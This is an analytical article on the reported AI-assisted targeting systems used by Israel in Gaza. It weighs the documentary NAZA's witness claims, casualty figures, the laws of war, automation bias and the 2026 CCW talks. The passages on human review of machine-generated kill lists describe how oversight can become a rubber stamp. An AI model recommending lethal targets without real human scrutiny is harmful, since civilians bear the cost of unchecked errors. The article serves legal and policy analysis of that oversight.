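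By early December 2026 more than 1.6 million people had seen the film in cinemas, according to its makers, but no Israeli cinema had accepted their offer of free screenings. The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza documentary NAZA to stream free online from December 7* reported on 5 December that the film would go online two days later, on The Guardian's website and a Hebrew-language site also open to viewers in Israel.

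Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* quotes Zamir, the chief of staff, as promising to "examine and advance possible legal actions" over the film and the people involved in it. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he planned to raise defamation damages twentyfold and strip citizenship from people who defame soldiers. He also called for those who took part in the film to be prosecuted. These threats give witnesses a strong reason to stay anonymous, although the IDF complains that nobody can verify anonymous witnesses.

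### The approval for 500 deaths

The film's most disputed figure comes from a single witness. *NAZA's allegation of a system* (Grobman, 2026), a critical essay, quotes the witness as saying that "there was once an approval for 500" and notes that the witness did not know how many people had died. The senior officer who spoke to Ben Kimon called the number baseless and said the approval levels reach only a few dozen. On 1 October the IDF said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". It added that nobody had seriously alleged a strike that killed so many.

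The last point is somewhat persuasive, because Gaza's health authorities and journalists would probably have noticed a single strike that killed 500 people. The bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, among the deadliest strikes that reporters have documented, killed more than 120 civilians. But an approved strike may never take place, or may kill far fewer people than expected. The film gives no date, place or target for the approval, so outsiders cannot look for the strike.

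The witness may also have misunderstood what he saw. Abraham told Reuters that "it can be 500 NAZA" when the IDF destroys whole villages or neighbourhoods, which sounds like a total for many buildings. The New York Times reported that an order of 8 October 2023 let strikes across Gaza endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and that the IDF removed this cap two days later. If the witness saw a figure like that, he could have taken it for the limit on one strike. There is no direct evidence that he did, and the approval for 500 remains unconfirmed.

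The senior officer's figure of a few dozen is doubtful too. Both Abraham's sources and the Times reported strikes for which commanders accepted a risk to more than 100 civilians. The IDF was more careful in its written statement than the officer was. It ruled out 500 and numbers close to it but did not mention 100.

### How much could the witnesses see?

Critics of the film argue that its witnesses saw only part of the process. Grobman points out that one calls his role "technical" and another calls himself a "small cog". Zlochin objects to Abraham's statement in an interview that officers hear babies crying and "still order another strike", because intelligence officers do not order strikes. They pass their work to planners and commanders, who may change or reject it.

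The critics conclude that an estimate is not an approval. Suppose an intelligence officer writes that a strike would kill 20 civilians. A planner may then choose a smaller bomb, wait until the family has gone out, or warn the residents, and the commander may approve a strike expected to kill two. An officer who never saw the revised plan would honestly remember the number 20. The IDF makes the same argument, according to i24NEWS, and Zlochin cites a reserve officer who helped develop the estimates and who says they were meant to prompt such changes. The IDF also complains that the film leaves out the planners, legal advisers and commanders who take part in the later stages (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*).

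The Guardian replied on 1 October that the participants included people involved in operations and in the final authorisation of strikes. The Israeli newspaper Maariv reports that The Guardian called it false to describe all 24 as junior officers, and said the investigation drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources. The directors themselves said that "most" were intelligence officers, so some may not have been. As reported, The Guardian did not say how many of the 24 helped to approve strikes.

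The IDF has not been consistent about the witnesses either. On 11 September it said it could not verify whether they had served in the military. Two weeks later the official who spoke to i24NEWS said all of them had served in the first of the seven stages. He may have inferred this from what they described, but he could not have known it if nobody knew who they were.

The critics' argument is strong against the testimony about the approval for 500, which a junior officer might easily misread. It is much weaker against the claim that officers barely checked whether a man was a militant. The IDF says intelligence officers make that judgment, so the people in the first stage are the right witnesses to how it was made.

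The IDF also objects that the filmmakers did not put their allegations to it before release and later refused to give it a copy, so it had to rely on press coverage and a representative who attended a public screening. This objection is reasonable, since the IDF might have given specific answers if the filmmakers had sent it a list of specific strikes in advance.

The IDF accuses the filmmakers of manipulating the interviews. In *The Real "NAZA"*, written for the media-monitoring group HonestReporting, O'Donoghue (2026) alleges that the film selectively edited remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, and that Abraham asked leading questions. In one exchange, Abraham asks an intelligence operative whether he knows of cases at the International Criminal Court that were withdrawn because of operations he took part in. The man replies, "Definitely," but the film identifies no such case. Neither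 example concerns the approval of strikes, but if Abraham questioned the targeting officers in the same way, their agreement would be weaker evidence than an unprompted account. The unedited interviews would show whether he did, though releasing them could expose the witnesses.

### The 83 percent finding

In August 2025 Abraham and Emma Graham-Harrison of The Guardian published a finding based on a classified database as well as on witnesses. According to Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025), Israeli military intelligence kept a list of named fighters from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and by May 2025 had marked 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had counted 52,928 deaths by then. Subtracting the 8,900 fighters leaves 44,028 people, or 83 percent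 of the dead.

The calculation counts everyone not on the list as a civilian, including dead fighters whom Israel could not name, recent recruits, and members of other armed groups. If the dead included 5,000 such people, the civilian share would fall to 74 percent. For the share to be half, Israel would have to have killed about 17,600 fighters besides the 8,900 it had named, almost twice as many.

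Other errors would raise the civilian share. Some of the "probably dead" may be alive, Israel may have listed some civilians as fighters, and the ministry's count leaves out many bodies still under the rubble. Common Dreams gives the figure as "at least 83%", but "at least" isn't justified when errors could push the figure either way. Still, there would have to be a very large number of missing fighters to change the conclusion that most of the dead were civilians.

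The IDF confirmed that the database exists and called the published figures "incorrect" but gave no others. Israeli officials have claimed a much lower civilian share of deaths, and an intelligence source who had served in Gaza offered the reporters an explanation: "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." In one case the investigation described, a battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people whom it recorded as terrorists, and an officer from the unit later testified that all but two were unarmed.

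The 83 percent figure covers everyone killed in 19 months of war, whether by ground troops, artillery or air strikes. Nobody has published a separate figure for strikes on people Lavender marked or buildings the Gospel recommended.

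## Is a person's approval enough to make such targeting lawful and controlled?

An officer can study a file for an hour and still approve an unlawful attack. One officer in NAZA said he cleared strikes on homes where he knew a family was inside, so he had the information he needed to object. Whether those strikes were lawful depends on three duties that the laws of war place on the people who plan and order each attack.

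### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means an army may aim only at combatants and military objects. Members of an armed group's fighting wing count as lawful targets, so the IDF may attack a junior militant even when he is asleep at home. Communicating like a militant does not make a civil defence worker a lawful target.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The law sets no numerical limit, and the Jerusalem Post calls the calculation "highly elastic" and notes that the law does not require an attack to kill fewer civilians than combatants. But if proportionality depends on the circumstances of each strike, commanders cannot determine it by fixing a limit on civilian deaths in advance for every man of a given rank. Killing one junior fighter usually brings little military gain, so a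 strike could fall within the reported limits and still be unlawful.

An army must take all feasible precautions to verify its target and spare civilians, including in its choice of weapon and timing. This duty matters most for the reported use of Where's Daddy? to bomb men at home. If the IDF could have struck a man elsewhere, with fewer people around and for a similar military gain, it was obliged to do so. But it may have had no other chance to find some of these men. In a 2024 statement quoted by The Conversation, the IDF said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

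No treaty bans decision-support systems, the software that informs or recommends a decision a person formally makes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, sets out how existing law applies to them in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The people who plan, order or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment. A commander cannot pass this duty to a machine or to whoever built it.

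Criminal guilt is harder to prove than a breach of these duties, because war crimes generally require intent. An officer who honestly believed a false score might commit no crime, even if the army failed in its duty to verify the target.

### Does the software improve verification?

Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that Israeli forces would be violating the laws of war if they acted on the tools "without sufficient scrutiny or additional information" and harmed civilians as a result. The statement leaves open how much scrutiny is sufficient.

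Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, gives the fullest legal defence in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argues that analysts in a modern war have more intelligence than they can read, and that overlooked or misrouted information causes many targeting errors. Software that gathers everything known about a building or a person can show an analyst a missed report, replace outdated information and leave more time for judgment. He also suggests that failing to use such tools could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions.

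Schmitt also considers the reported 20-second review misleading in isolation, because it is one step in a longer process. Israeli experts cited in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) likewise place the tools at the "very preliminary stages" of authorising a target. But the later steps may never check again who the man is. Schmitt writes that a soldier can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying a suspected fighter who is not fighting at the time takes far more effort. According to the insiders, the men on Lavender's list were often at home.

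Schmitt's defence also depends on the analyst having a reason to suspect someone before consulting Lavender. In his example, that reason is an intercepted call about a rocket attack, and the analyst asks Lavender for everything else the IDF holds on the man. In the officers' account, Lavender supplies the names, so suspicion starts with its score, and an analyst who adds no other evidence has not verified anything. Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems. His argument is a good one if the IDF's description is accurate, but it does not defend what the officers report.

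Some legal scholars doubt that the promised benefits have appeared. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that claims of better legal compliance "sit uneasily with empirical evidence" from recent wars, including the one in Gaza. Other commentators, whom Schmitt quotes, argue that AI makes verification harder because it raises the pace of operations and widens the pool of targets. Software may improve the file on each target and also leave less time to read it.

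Defenders also say that unlawful strikes come from policy and not from the tool. In the insiders' accounts, people did make the choices that mattered most: to treat every junior militant as a target, to accept more civilian deaths, and to ask for less confirmation. But an army that had to find each junior militant by hand would struggle to bomb them by the thousand. The tool made the policy practical, even if the people who set the policy bear the blame for it.

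Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, defends the speed of the targeting. She argues that Israel had hostages to free and allies demanding a quick end to the war, and that analysts could not have vetted tens of thousands of targets in a few weeks. Without Lavender, she writes, the IDF would have resorted to flattening whole areas with less precise fire.

The time pressure was real, and what counts as a feasible precaution depends on the time available, but careful review of the list was more achievable than Neustein suggests. Even at Lavender's reported peak of 37,000 names, 100 analysts spending half an hour on each would have finished in about 23 eight-hour shifts. Half an hour may be too little to establish that a man is a fighter, but it is 90 times as long as the officers said they took. Flattening whole areas would be illegal because it is indiscriminate,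 so hurried strikes should instead be compared with the lawful alternatives of checking further or striking fewer people.

### Automation bias

Even an officer who has time to check may not use that time well. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question. It says the bias is stronger under pressure and can turn the person approving an attack into a "human rubber stamp".

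Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested a version of this in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Several hundred participants played the operator of an armed drone and saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

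The participants were not trained officers and had only a glimpse, so it was reasonable for them to doubt themselves. An analyst with transcripts of a man's calls should be harder to sway. But an analyst who sees only a name and a score has even less to go on than the participants, who at least formed a view before they saw the machine's output.

Schmitt also describes the opposite tendency. He writes that experienced soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine, and that commanders in particular dislike losing control of decisions. This may be true of a commander weighing a major strike, but it is less reassuring about an intelligence officer working through a long list of strangers, because he has no instincts about any of them.

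### What would make review count as control?

A reviewer needs enough time for the difficulty of the case and must spend it examining the evidence. The ICRC recommends that developers build systems that show users how the inputs led to the output, how current the data are, and how much weight each dataset carries. It also says users must be able to challenge the result. Schmitt understands that analysts can open the raw intelligence behind the Gospel's suggestions. This would satisfy part of the recommendation, but access protects nobody if analysts don't have to look at the intelligence, which insiders said was the case with Lavender.

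The reviewer must also be free to say no. An Israeli analyst can formally reject a suggestion, but in practice, when superiors count the targets an officer produces, each rejection hurts him, while a mistaken approval that nobody investigates does not. An army that wanted real review would give officers credit for good rejections.

Finally, someone outside the unit should be able to check the work. That would require a record, for each target, of the score, the cut-off in force, the evidence the reviewer opened, the time spent, the reasons for approval, and who died in the strike. The ICRC recommends reviews after attacks and new testing whenever a change alters what a system does, as lowering the cut-off surely would.

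An army could use records like these to measure how much control its reviewers have. If a sample shows that one name in ten is wrong and reviewers reject only one in a hundred, they are missing most of the errors. The army could also add files it knows to be wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The IDF has published no such figures, so its statement that people make the decisions is hard to test.

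The ICRC says states must conduct legal reviews of decision-support systems that form part of how they use weapons, and that the reviews must take automation bias into account. It bases this on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that Israel has not joined. But Israel accepts some of the treaty's rules as binding custom, and Schmitt says these include its definition of a military objective.

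### Thousands of lawful-looking strikes

Even if reviewers did all this well, Ben Daniel would still object, because the laws of war assess attacks one at a time, which he says "tells us almost nothing about the result" once an army produces targets by the thousand. If officers approve 2,000 strikes, each expected to kill five civilians, they have accepted 10,000 civilian deaths, but the proportionality rule does not require anyone to add them up. An army can choose to keep such a total, as the IDF reportedly did for two days in October 2023 under its daily cap for the whole of Gaza.

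Ben Daniel also argues that precision encourages more attacks, and that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start but could not have carried it out on this scale without AI. He and Neustein both believe that the IDF could not have produced so many individual targets by hand. Without AI, Ben Daniel expects that the IDF would have killed fewer people, while Neustein expects that its bombing would have been cruder. Ben Daniel's evidence partly supports her, because he reports that Netanyahu, when told the army lacked approved targets, answered, "Bring down buildings." A government determined to destroy a city can do so without software. AI more plausibly gave the IDF the means to attack so many named people, with a file to justify each strike.

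The pattern does matter in other branches of law. Crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and genocide requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part, so investigators look at orders, statements and results across a whole campaign. Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, and the UN's commission of inquiry on the occupied Palestinian territory reached the same conclusion in September 2025. Israel rejects both findings and says it is fighting Hamas, not the people of Gaza.

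In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the two were responsible for war crimes, including starvation as a method of warfare, and for crimes against humanity. The warrants are not convictions, and Israel denies the accusations and disputes the court's jurisdiction.

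### Will the Geneva talks cover these systems?

A person's approval is probably not enough. On 4 September 2026, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In the IDF's process, as both sides describe it, officers approve the target and others carry out the strike. The expert group's description sets no minimum for how careful the intervention must be, so even a 20-second approval could keep a system outside it.

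In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomes draft requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The same requirements would be useful for a system that recommends thousands of people for attack, but they don't apply to it because a person clicks "approve". Legal scholars have also paid much less attention to these systems than to autonomous weapons, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*.

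The September text does, however, cover weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the new phrase might cover sensors and analytical software that only supply data to an autonomous weapon. Lavender might therefore count as part of the weapon if the IDF connected it directly to drones that attacked without further approval, but it would not count while people approve and carry out the strikes.

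Some delegates wanted to narrow the description further by exempting weapons whose specific targets a person has already determined. Ireland called this a loophole because the person's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates, according to an automatic transcript of the 31 August session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A decision to bomb a man at home also becomes less reliable with time, as the officer's information about the house goes out of date.

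On 21 November 2026, the convention's member states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding (Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026)). Because the convention works by consensus, any of the three could block an attempt to add decision-support systems.

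States have discussed these systems more directly at the UN General Assembly, which in December 2024 asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI as a whole. The ICRC wrote its recommendations on decision support in response. The recommendations are not binding, but the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions already are.
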